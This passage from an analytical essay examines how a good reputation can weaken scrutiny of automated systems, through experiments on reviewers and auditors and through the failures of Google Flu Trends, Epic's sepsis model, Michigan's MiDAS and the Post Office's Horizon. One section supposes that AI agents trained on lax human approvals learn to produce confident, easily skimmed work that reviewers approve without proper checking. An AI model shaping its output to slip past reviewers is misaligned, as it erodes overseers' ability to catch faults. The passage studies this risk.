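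Klayman and Ha argued that positive testing is often sensible, especially when what someone is looking for is rare. Suppose the benefits agency's system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Forty are among the 500 decisions that involve handwritten forms, and the other 60 involve self-employed claimants who used a different form. A manager who believes that all the errors involve handwritten forms will find about eight if she checks 100 of those forms. If she checks 100 of the other 9,500 decisions at random, she will probably find one or none.

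Checking the handwritten forms finds errors faster, but it can't show that most errors are elsewhere. The manager would need to check about 470 decisions that she expects to be correct to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the other 60 errors. A good reputation makes those checks harder to justify, because her current approach keeps producing results that fit her belief.

An organisation can build the same problem into its reporting. After the award, the agency's board might ask for a dashboard that tracks payment times and savings. The board could then check the claim behind the award, because it would see if payments slowed or savings fell, but it would not see whether the system was treating honest claimants as fraudsters.

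Suppose in one month the system holds 300 payments of 800 euros each and releases the other 9,700 after an average of three days. Fifty of the held payments belong to honest claimants, and the officers do not correct those decisions. The dashboard shows savings of 240,000 euros and an average payment time of three days. But the agency owes 40,000 euros of that money to the 50 honest claimants, and their waiting time is missing from the average because the agency has not paid them.

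If the system wrongly holds another 50 payments, the reported savings rise by 40,000 euros and the average payment time stays about the same, so the board sees an improvement when more claimants are being wrongly accused. Adding the claimants to the average later would not help much, because even if the first 50 waited 60 days for their money, the average would rise only from 3.0 to about 3.3 days.

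The agency needs a separate count of honest claimants whose payments it has held, and of how long they waited. It could get this by re-examining a random sample of held payments and recording successful appeals. A complaint that reaches only the appeals office does not change the board's figures.

### Programmers reviewing an AI agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do when an AI agent's work contains a fault that routine checks don't reveal. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. People said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the AI had repeatedly done well. Some chose not to check, but others realised only after an obvious failure how little they had checked. One had started paying more attention after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

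The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. An AI agent produced correct code for two tasks, code with a silent fault for two and code that visibly failed for two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could move on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent fault passed, while code that visibly failed did not and came with a comment explaining the problem.

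Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). They readily recognised visible failures. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants caught these, but that figure would mean little because participants could not continue until the checks passed.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had found a silent fault. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the fault and 4.12 when they did not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the fault in place.

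Very few participants did nothing beyond the required checks. The researchers used their messages to the agent, tests and edits to trace how far each review of a silent fault had progressed:

| How the review ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks | 23 |
| Participant tested a different possible fault | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
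| Participant recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the fault | 28 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running an example without a refund would not reveal the fault. Testing a cancelled charge, though aimed at a plausible risk, would not reveal it either. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero, but would still have to realise that it should have been zero.

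Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Longer reviews did not necessarily cause more detection, since finding and repairing a fault takes time. More experienced Python programmers found more faults, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents did not predict success.

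Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed. They made additional checks in about the same share of tasks in both rounds (92% and 91%), but recognised the fault more often in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result is still a good reason to look at what reviewers test as well as how often they test.

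A visible failure may also have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had reviewed a correct piece of code in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, the 11 cases came from only six people. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should also have returned to about its usual 39% rather than falling to 9%. Chance or some other difference between the groups probably accounts for part of the gap.

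### Changing what people hear about a system

None of the search and code-review experiments described so far manipulated a system's reputation. Wolfe and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues changed how often targets appeared, while Evans and colleagues changed both their frequency and the setting. Drew and colleagues gave radiologists a task and added something unrelated to it. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the agent's code was faulty and whether the fault was visible. To test praise directly, researchers have to tell people different things about the same system and measure how those people search.

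Knocton and colleagues came closer to testing this with a mine-detection aid. They told some of their 70 participants how often to expect false alarms on each setting and told the others nothing. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, while informed participants' threshold for reporting one changed less. The informed group also trusted the aid more, but the information did not affect participants' ability to tell whether a mine was present. Information about a system can therefore change how people interpret evidence without improving their ability to detect it. But the researchers gave participants accurate information about errors, which is very different from giving a system an award.

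An earlier experiment by Kunar and Watson tested reputation more directly, using an automated aid that highlighted possible cancers in mammograms. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that people were more likely to search thoroughly when the researchers had told them the aid was less accurate. This suggests that a good reputation can shorten a search, although making a system sound worse is not quite the same as praising it. The result also contrasts with the safari experiment, where reputation made little lasting difference.

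Patterson and Kunar varied the wording of an aid's messages across four experiments with a total of 152 participants. People searched 300 mammograms, of which 30 contained a simulated cancer. The aid correctly flagged 20 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images. Depending on the experiment, it displayed "Cancer Present" or the less certain "Cancer Likely". In two of the experiments, it also displayed a message when it found nothing, such as "Cancer Absent".

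People relied too much on every version of the aid, but they missed fewer cancers when it used the more definite wording and displayed a message only when it suspected cancer. Confident wording therefore does not always harm detection, at least when it points to a possible fault. Patterson and Kunar had expected people to search more thoroughly when the aid stayed silent than when it told them there was no cancer. The benefits agency's system gives this kind of reassurance thousands of times a month, whenever it marks a claim as low risk.

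## How organisations come to check a successful system less

The officers, radiologists and programmers described so far could examine each case themselves. Managers, auditors and regulators mostly read summaries and decide how much checking other people do. Their good impression of a system can therefore reduce scrutiny even if every reviewer stays alert. Most of the relevant experiments come from financial auditing, where auditors decide how closely to test the accounts of a company that seems well run.

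### A favourable view of the client

Many auditors assess a client's business model as a whole before judging the risk of error in each account. O'Donnell and Schultz (2005), in *The halo effect in business risk audits*, tested whether the broad assessment affects the detailed ones. In two laboratory experiments, experienced auditors reviewed accounts with changes that did not fit what they knew about the client's operations. Rising sales alongside falling factory output would be an example.

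Auditors who had carried out the broad assessment were less likely than those who had not to adjust their view of an account's risk in response to such a change. Those who had formed a favourable view of the client were also less likely to adjust it than those with an unfavourable one. O'Donnell and Schultz conclude that the halo effect made auditors more tolerant of inconsistent figures. Some tolerance may be reasonable, because a well-run company is more likely to have an innocent explanation for an inconsistent figure. The experiments are better evidence that auditors' overall view of a client influences their detailed judgements than that this influence is always a mistake.

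A later experiment, however, with 40 experienced auditors from two of the largest firms, used a different case and found no strong evidence of a halo effect. *Do “Superstar” CEOs Impair Auditors’ Independence and Professional Skepticism?* (Harvin, 2016) tested reputation more directly by giving some auditors a client with a celebrated chief executive. These auditors did not rate the client's strategic risk lower than the other auditors did. Harvin thinks the scenario may not have made the celebrated executive different enough from the ordinary one, so this is only weak evidence that fame has no effect.

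A manager's confidence can also affect how much auditors test. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors’ eyes* describes an experiment in which 67 senior auditors heard a client's managers explain its figures either confidently or hesitantly. Auditors relied more on confident explanations and ran fewer tests, but only when the company was high-risk. If the same is true of analytics systems, a confident sponsor could lead reviewers to check high-risk systems less.

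An organisation can carry over last year's good opinion without reassessing it. An audit firm may start this year's file from a copy of last year's, with the old risk ratings already filled in. *Mitigating workpaper default effects that impair auditors risk assessment accuracy* examines how such defaults can lead auditors to miss changes in a client's risk. A benefits agency that renews approval of its fraud detection system by updating the previous form could likewise miss changes in the system's risk.

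### Judging a decision by its result

A manager who cuts checking and then has a year without problems will probably seem to have made a good decision. Outcome bias is the tendency to let a result affect the judgement of a decision more than it should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05 when he died, even though the physician had the same information both times.

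Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the unsuccessful version higher in 9.3%, and both the same in the rest. Many students remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably reduced the effect. The effect was larger in a later replication with 692 people, in which separate groups judged the successes and the failures.

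The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. To make this less likely, Baron and Hershey asked 40 students about bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. Asking people to ignore results may not help much. After the medical experiment, seven of the eight students the researchers questioned said outcomes should not count, yet all seven had shown the bias.

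The outcome of a decision is useful evidence of its quality when the person judging it knows less than the person who made it. Baron and Hershey accept that a disaster is a reason to suspect a bad decision, and observe that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. But a few good years are poor evidence about the risk of a rare failure. Suppose cutting review creates a 10% chance of a serious failure each year. About 73 of every 100 agencies that cut review will have no such failure for three years, and their boards may all conclude that the decision was sound.

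### When a check finds nothing

Outcome bias also affects how supervisors treat the people who check. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 audit seniors from two large international firms to evaluate a fictional junior called Sam, who had noticed an inconsistency in a division's revenue, investigated it and gone over his time budget. Some seniors read that the accounts turned out to be correct, and others read that Sam had found a significant misstatement, caused by an overseas operation recording revenue too early.

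The seniors rated Sam on a scale from -5 to 5, where 0 meant that he had met expectations. His average rating was 1.65 when he found nothing and 3.26 when he found the misstatement. An earlier experiment with 96 seniors produced almost the same figures. Both ratings are above 0, so the seniors did not consider the fruitless investigation bad work. But a junior who wants promotion would still have a reason to avoid investigations that might find nothing.

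Brazel and colleagues also added an explanation of Sam's extra work to the budget file. The explanation made seniors more likely to see the extra hours as a normal cost when Sam had found nothing, but it did not reduce the gap in his ratings.

As a system improves, more of the checks on it find nothing wrong. Suppose an officer reviews 200 randomly chosen decisions a month and catches 80% of the faults in them. If 4% of decisions are wrong, she will find at least one fault almost every month. If 1% are wrong, she will find none in about one month in five. A manager who judges her by the number of faults she finds will rate her lower after the system improves, even if she works just as carefully.

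### Treating near misses as successes

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

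In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data about possible failures, and gave some of them an additional paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more likely to choose a risky option. Surviving a danger can be some evidence that it is smaller than expected, so the researchers considered whether these participants had lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. They concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering that estimate.

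Suppose the benefits agency's system wrongly cancelled a batch of payments in six of the last 24 months, but each time a clerk happened to notice before payday. If a clerk notices such errors 80% of the time, the chance of harm to claimants is 25% × 20%, or 5% a month, and about 46% over the next year. A manager who counts only harm to claimants would see two years without a problem and miss the warning in the six cancelled batches.

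Near misses can make people either complacent or more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and offshore oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. The manager's conclusion may therefore depend on whether the monthly report describes a near miss as "no claimants affected" or "payments saved by chance".

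### How an anomaly becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a series of such judgements can loosen an organisation's standards. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber O-rings formed the seal. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after earlier flights. Vaughan called the process that led NASA to keep flying the normalisation of deviance:

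1. **An anomaly appears.** The engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, but they found erosion after a flight in 1981.
2. **The outcome is acceptable.** The shuttle had returned safely, and tests and calculations suggested that the joint could withstand more damage.
3. **The organisation widens its tolerance.** Engineers and managers came to treat some erosion as an acceptable risk.
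4. **Another anomaly appears.** People compared later damage with what they had already accepted, rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures. They investigated problems and recorded their reasons for continuing, so the process did not require anyone to hide evidence or knowingly take a reckless risk.

Something similar could happen at the agency. Suppose managers investigate whenever the system holds more than 3% of payments. The share rises to 3.6%, they find no obvious harm, and they make 3.6% the new limit. If they raise the limit by a fifth three more times, it will reach 6.2%, more than double the original, although nobody approved an increase of more than a fifth at once.

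Raising a limit can be right, especially if the original figure was a guess. The agency would have a good reason if it had re-examined a random sample of the extra held payments and found that nearly all were fraudulent. A lack of complaints would be a much weaker reason, because some honest claimants do not complain.

Vaughan's account is a detailed history of one organisation that attracted attention because of a disaster. Organisations that relax their standards without serious consequences are rarely studied in such detail. Her work shows how standards can slip, but not how often this ends badly. Applying it to automated analytics systems is also an argument by analogy.

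### Staff, responsibility and sponsors

The experiments on Sam suggest one reason an organisation might cut its review team. If managers judge checks by what they find, the people who review the most reliable system will seem the least productive. But the experiments measured ratings of one employee, so the effect on staffing is an inference.

Having several layers of overseers can also weaken each layer, because people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students hear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% reported it before the voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but an emergency differs too much from routine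 review to show how large the effect would be in an office.

A reviewer who catches 80% of faults lets 20% through. Two such reviewers, working independently, let only 4% through. But if each relies on the other and catches only half the faults, together they let 25% through. That is worse than one careful reviewer, although the board would still see two signatures on every decision.

People who have publicly praised a system may also have reasons not to look for faults in it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students allocating a company's development money gave more to a struggling division when they had chosen it themselves. This is evidence that people can persist with a choice they have committed to, but Staw did not test whether they avoid checking it.

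A sponsor's incentive to audit a system depends on how likely a fault is to come out anyway. Suppose a minister would lose one unit of reputation by announcing a fault that her own audit had found, and four if a newspaper exposed it. If the system has a fault that an audit would find, she loses one unit by commissioning the audit. If she doesn't commission it, her expected loss is four units multiplied by the chance of exposure. If she considers only her reputation, she should commission the audit when that chance is above 25%. Below that, skipping the audit is better for her reputation, even if claimants are losing money.

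An agency can also come to depend on the supplier's expertise. After the system has worked well for a few years, the agency may stop training people to assess claims without it, and eventually have nobody who can tell whether the supplier's explanation of an error is right. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this and recommend that people keep practising the underlying task without AI. Their argument that success leads to lost expertise is plausible, but they don't measure this effect in organisations.

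An organisation may be unable to carry out some checks even if it keeps its experts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that when AI agents from different organisations interact, they can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. This problem can arise whether or not an agent is successful, but a successful agent may encounter it sooner if its owner gives it more work outside the organisation.

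### Incentives around AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the current incentives for developing and using AI agents weaken human oversight. Developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and the amount of work completed, and treat oversight separately. They leave most of the checking to users but don't give them good tools for it. Users who want a task finished also benefit from approving the agent's work, so the people responsible for stopping a bad action often have a reason to allow it.

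Approvals can then make a system appear better than it is. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and evaluate agents using signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval. If reviewers approve every correct output and 20% of wrong ones, approval is a useful sign of quality, because correct outputs are 80 percentage points more likely to receive it. If the reviewers tire and approve 95% of wrong outputs, the difference falls to five points and approval becomes a much weaker sign of quality.

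A developer who trains an agent on those approvals may teach it to produce work that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues expect such an agent to give more confident summaries and simpler plans that reviewers can skim. This would weaken checking further, which they present as a possible feedback loop. To test it, researchers would have to check whether poor review changed the agent's style and whether the new style led reviewers to miss more faults.

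### Why success can bring more scrutiny

Fame can also attract people who want to find faults. A journalist has a better story if a prize-winning system has wrongly accused thousands of people, and a researcher may get more attention for testing a system that others have heard of. Lawyers may be more interested in a widely used system because more people could have a claim. In the minister's case, publicity makes exposure more likely and could make an audit worthwhile for her. This argument is as plausible as the one about sponsors, but no direct measurements support either.

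Outside scrutiny cannot fully replace internal review. Journalists can interview people whose payments the agency stopped, but they usually cannot open a random sample of case files. They are also more likely to hear about wrongly stopped payments than about fraudulent claims that the system paid. If managers cut internal review because they assume outsiders will notice any problem, they are relying on people who may not have checked.

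Moving reviewers away from a reliable system can be good management. Suppose an agency has two systems, one wrong in 1% of decisions and the other in 4%, and can make 2,000 random checks a month. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the decisions they check, dividing the checks equally will find about 40 errors a month. Moving 900 checks from the more reliable system to the other will find about 62. The 100 checks left on the reliable system would still give some warning if it got worse.

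This reasoning is weaker when people can exploit the gaps. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes an audit game in which auditors concentrated on accounts they considered high-risk. When the researcher prompted them to think about how managers would anticipate their strategy, they used more resources and put almost all of the extra into "low-risk" accounts. A fraudster who learns that the agency no longer checks a certain kind of claim has a reason to submit that kind, so a low fault rate under close review may not last once the review stops.

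### Finding out which tendency is stronger

Researchers could compare systems that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be fairly similar. They would need to measure internal scrutiny before and after the award, through reviewer hours per thousand decisions, the share of files opened and the share of planted errors caught. If the share of planted errors caught fell from 70% to 50% for the winners and from 70% to 65% for the runners-up, the award would appear to have reduced detection by 15 percentage points.

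To judge whether a smaller review team has made scrutiny inadequate, researchers would also need to find out where the reviewers went and whether the organisation had reliable evidence that the system's fault rate was low. The change was probably justified if the reviewers moved to a riskier system and total losses fell, but not if they left because managers had counted unexamined decisions as successes.

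The time a fault lasts before anyone finds it is a better measure of the effect of fame than the number of faults found, because people who search more tend to find more. Researchers could have independent experts re-examine random samples of old decisions from both groups, work out when each fault began, and record whether an employee or an outsider discovered it. If reviewers of winning systems caught fewer planted errors but people still found real faults in those systems sooner, outside scrutiny would be more than making up for the loss of internal checking.

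## Four praised or trusted systems that failed

Without a comparison of that kind, much of the evidence from real organisations comes from detailed investigations of failures. Four well-documented failures involve a flu tracker, a hospital warning system, an American state's fraud-detection software and the British Post Office's accounting system. It is useful that these systems received very different amounts of praise, because something else must explain weak scrutiny of a system that received little.

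### Google Flu Trends

In 2009, *Nature* published a method for using Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already measured the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures were usually about two weeks old. The method, called Google Flu Trends, used current searches to estimate the same share. It soon became a standard example of what researchers could do with very large datasets.

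Google's engineers maintained the model, but nobody had a formal duty to check it. Anyone could compare its estimates with the CDC's figures once those came out. This made the model much easier to check than a fraud score, because whether a case was really fraud may never be known.

The method was prone to accidental matches from the beginning. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. If one irrelevant term in a million happened to follow the flu season, there would be 50 of them, more than the 45 terms the model used. The engineers found that searches about high school basketball, a winter sport, rose and fell with flu, and they removed such terms by hand. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argues that this should have warned them that the model was partly detecting winter.

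Flu Trends then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google updated the model that year, then made few changes until October 2013. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was predicting more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC estimated.

The errors had started much earlier. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The other eight weeks can split those 100 into at most nine runs, so at least one run must have lasted 12 weeks or more. If each week were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance of any given 12 weeks all being too high would be 1 in 4,096. The weeks were not independent, since one week's error helped predict the next, but somebody could have used that pattern to correct the estimates.

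A comparison with a simpler method would also have raised doubts. A 2010 study had already found that Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a simple projection from the CDC's older figures. By 2013 it was clearly worse, with an average error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a projection from old CDC data and the time of year. Combining Flu Trends with the CDC data reduced the error to 0.232, so it would have been useful as a supplement to that data.

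According to Lazer and colleagues, the most likely cause of the later errors was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Alarming news coverage may have contributed, but the overestimates lasted too long for that to explain them all.

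Of the four cases, Flu Trends best supports the idea that praise lowers scrutiny. People kept citing it as a model project after the 2010 study, although repeating the study's comparison required only public data. Secrecy also limited scrutiny, because outsiders could not rebuild the model without the 45 search terms, which Google never disclosed. The stakes may also have been too low to prompt much checking, since the CDC still collected its own data and a health official could reasonably have spent little time on Google's estimates. The 2014 analysis measured errors but not how often anyone looked for them, so it cannot show that Google's engineers checked less because of the praise.

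Later that year, the same researchers wrote in a reply, *Twitter* (2014), that these problems were not inherent to big data. Google stopped publishing new flu estimates in 2015.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, used data from 405,000 patient encounters to develop a model that predicts sepsis. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high.

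Accuracy figures for such models usually refer to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, and some had reported good results.

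In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in what they described as its first independent validation. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model would have raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

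These figures help explain why staff might not notice how poor the model was. It correctly flagged 843 patients, so only about one alert in eight was right. Staff could see those false alarms, but the missed cases were harder to recognise as a fault of the model. About 95% of the 31,484 patients who triggered no alert did not have sepsis, which could seem reassuring, but the absence of an alert reduced the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

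Epic's figure differs from the researchers' partly because they defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which imprecisely indicate when a patient becomes ill. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Epic objected that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked the required validation.

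The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which could make it look better than it was. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, an alert appears at three, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at five. Anyone who counts predictions made before five will record a success, although the doctor already suspected sepsis when the alert appeared. The University of Michigan reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

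Later studies found that accuracy varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version's AUC in external tests, so some hospitals got results as good as Epic's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that found the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

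Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Together with the pooled estimate in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, their results give this comparison:

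| Version | Who measured it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, at three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Wong and colleagues (2021), Michigan Medicine | 0.63 |
| First | *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis*, three studies combined | 0.65 |
| First | Wong and colleagues (2026), four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic, at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues (2026), four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

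The studies used different definitions of sepsis, so small differences between rows mean little, but the second version beat the first at every site. This time, Epic's own figures predicted its performance well. The second version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic said that as of August 2025, four years after the first independent study, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

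Hospitals were in the best position to check the model because they had the patient records. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. Many hospitals apparently never checked the model, so this does not look like a decline in checking after a good record. The American Council on Science and Health's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis* reports that the 2021 researchers attributed the model's wide adoption to how easily it fitted into existing records software and to loose federal regulation.

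The model's reputation may still have discouraged local testing. A manager who knows that hundreds of other hospitals use a model may assume that one of them has tested it. Epic's reported accuracy could also have made a local test seem unnecessary. But cost and secrecy explain at least as much of the lack of testing, because validation takes expert staff and a large set of records, and outsiders could not examine the proprietary model.

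### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. The agency had been under pressure to find more fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that the state's Auditor General estimated the cost of missed fraud and other mistakes at $260 million.

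A system that reported a lot of fraud would therefore have looked successful. Each finding could bring in repaid benefits and, under state law, penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. Any savings calculated from these findings would have included money from mistaken ones, as on the invented agency's dashboard.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Agency staff, the Auditor General and the US Department of Labor could all have checked its methods, but the agency let the system make many findings without an employee reviewing the case. Someone needed to check whether people had really worked in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

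MiDAS often inferred this from quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight weeks. Her wages average $400 a week over the quarter. The system compares that average with the zero she reported and flags $400 a week as hidden earnings. A reviewer who asked her employer for the weekly figures would see the mistake.

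Claimants' complaints brought the problem to public attention. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a local television station ran a series about innocent people whom the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars, and that in the autumn of 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In an April 2016 report, the Auditor General criticised the agency for not telling people clearly why it had accused them.

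In December 2016, the state announced that 93% of the fraud findings checked in a partial review were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The figure does not apply to all the system's decisions. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of every automatic finding.

The agency then worked through another 28,000 cases. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Wage averaging accounted for about 4,950 (72%) of the reversals. The Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed such findings unless employers supplied weekly wages, which they often didn't. A reversal therefore meant that the agency lacked evidence of fraud, and some of these claimants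 may have committed it.

Claimants sued, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The agency also began replacing MiDAS that year with a $78 million system, its director told the Auditor General in a letter (Dale, 2023). She blamed the old system on a previous governor, Rick Snyder. A new administration loses little by criticising a system its predecessor bought, but the state had published the 93% figure while Snyder was still in office.

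A good reputation does not easily explain this failure. The agency let MiDAS decide cases automatically almost from the start, so it did not relax its oversight after watching the system succeed. The Associated Press (2017) also counted at least five critical audits of the agency since 2011. But the 2011 audit was about missed fraud and overpayments, and the January 2017 audit pressed the agency to more aggressively pursue employers who owed it money. Both concerned money the state had lost, and an agency that responds only to that kind of criticism has little reason to look for claimants it has wrongly accused.

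The system produced the large numbers of fraud findings officials had hoped for, so they may have believed it was working and kept it running longer. But the wish to save staff time and recover money is enough to explain why nobody read the files.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The system recorded transactions and calculated how much money each branch should have. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them personally liable for shortfalls. When Horizon calculated the wrong figure, it could look as though a subpostmaster had stolen the difference.

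Horizon's reputation came from the Post Office's own assurances that it was robust, not from a prize or a famous paper. Fujitsu's engineers and the Post Office's managers were supposed to find faults, and the Post Office's investigators were supposed to establish what had happened to missing money. The Post Office could also bring prosecutions itself in England and Wales, so it could claim to have lost money, investigate the suspect, decide whether to charge them and vouch for the accounts.

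The courts were the last check, but a legal rule weakened it. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed the section, the courts returned to a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption saves time because an expert doesn't have to testify about every routine record, such as a bank statement. But it left subpostmasters to find evidence of a fault in a system whose technical records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

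A system can be reliable overall and still provide weak evidence against a particular person. Suppose that, in one year, software faults create large false shortfalls in 20 of 10,000 branches, and theft by subpostmasters causes real ones in another 20. The accounts are free of software faults in 99.8% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls are false. A court needs to know how often a shortfall like the one before it is real, which Horizon's overall reliability doesn't show.

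In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. The Post Office later brought in Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, but dismissed it in 2015. That year, the Post Office's senior lawyer sent the magazine a threatening letter about its reporting, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The article also reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its legal battle with subpostmasters.

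About 550 subpostmasters brought the group action that tested Horizon in court. During the trial, the Post Office asked the judge, Sir Peter Fraser, to withdraw from the case. He stayed on and found that bugs could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times (High Court, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, No 6, 2019). He compared the Post Office's position to "maintaining that the earth is flat", according to Law Gazette.

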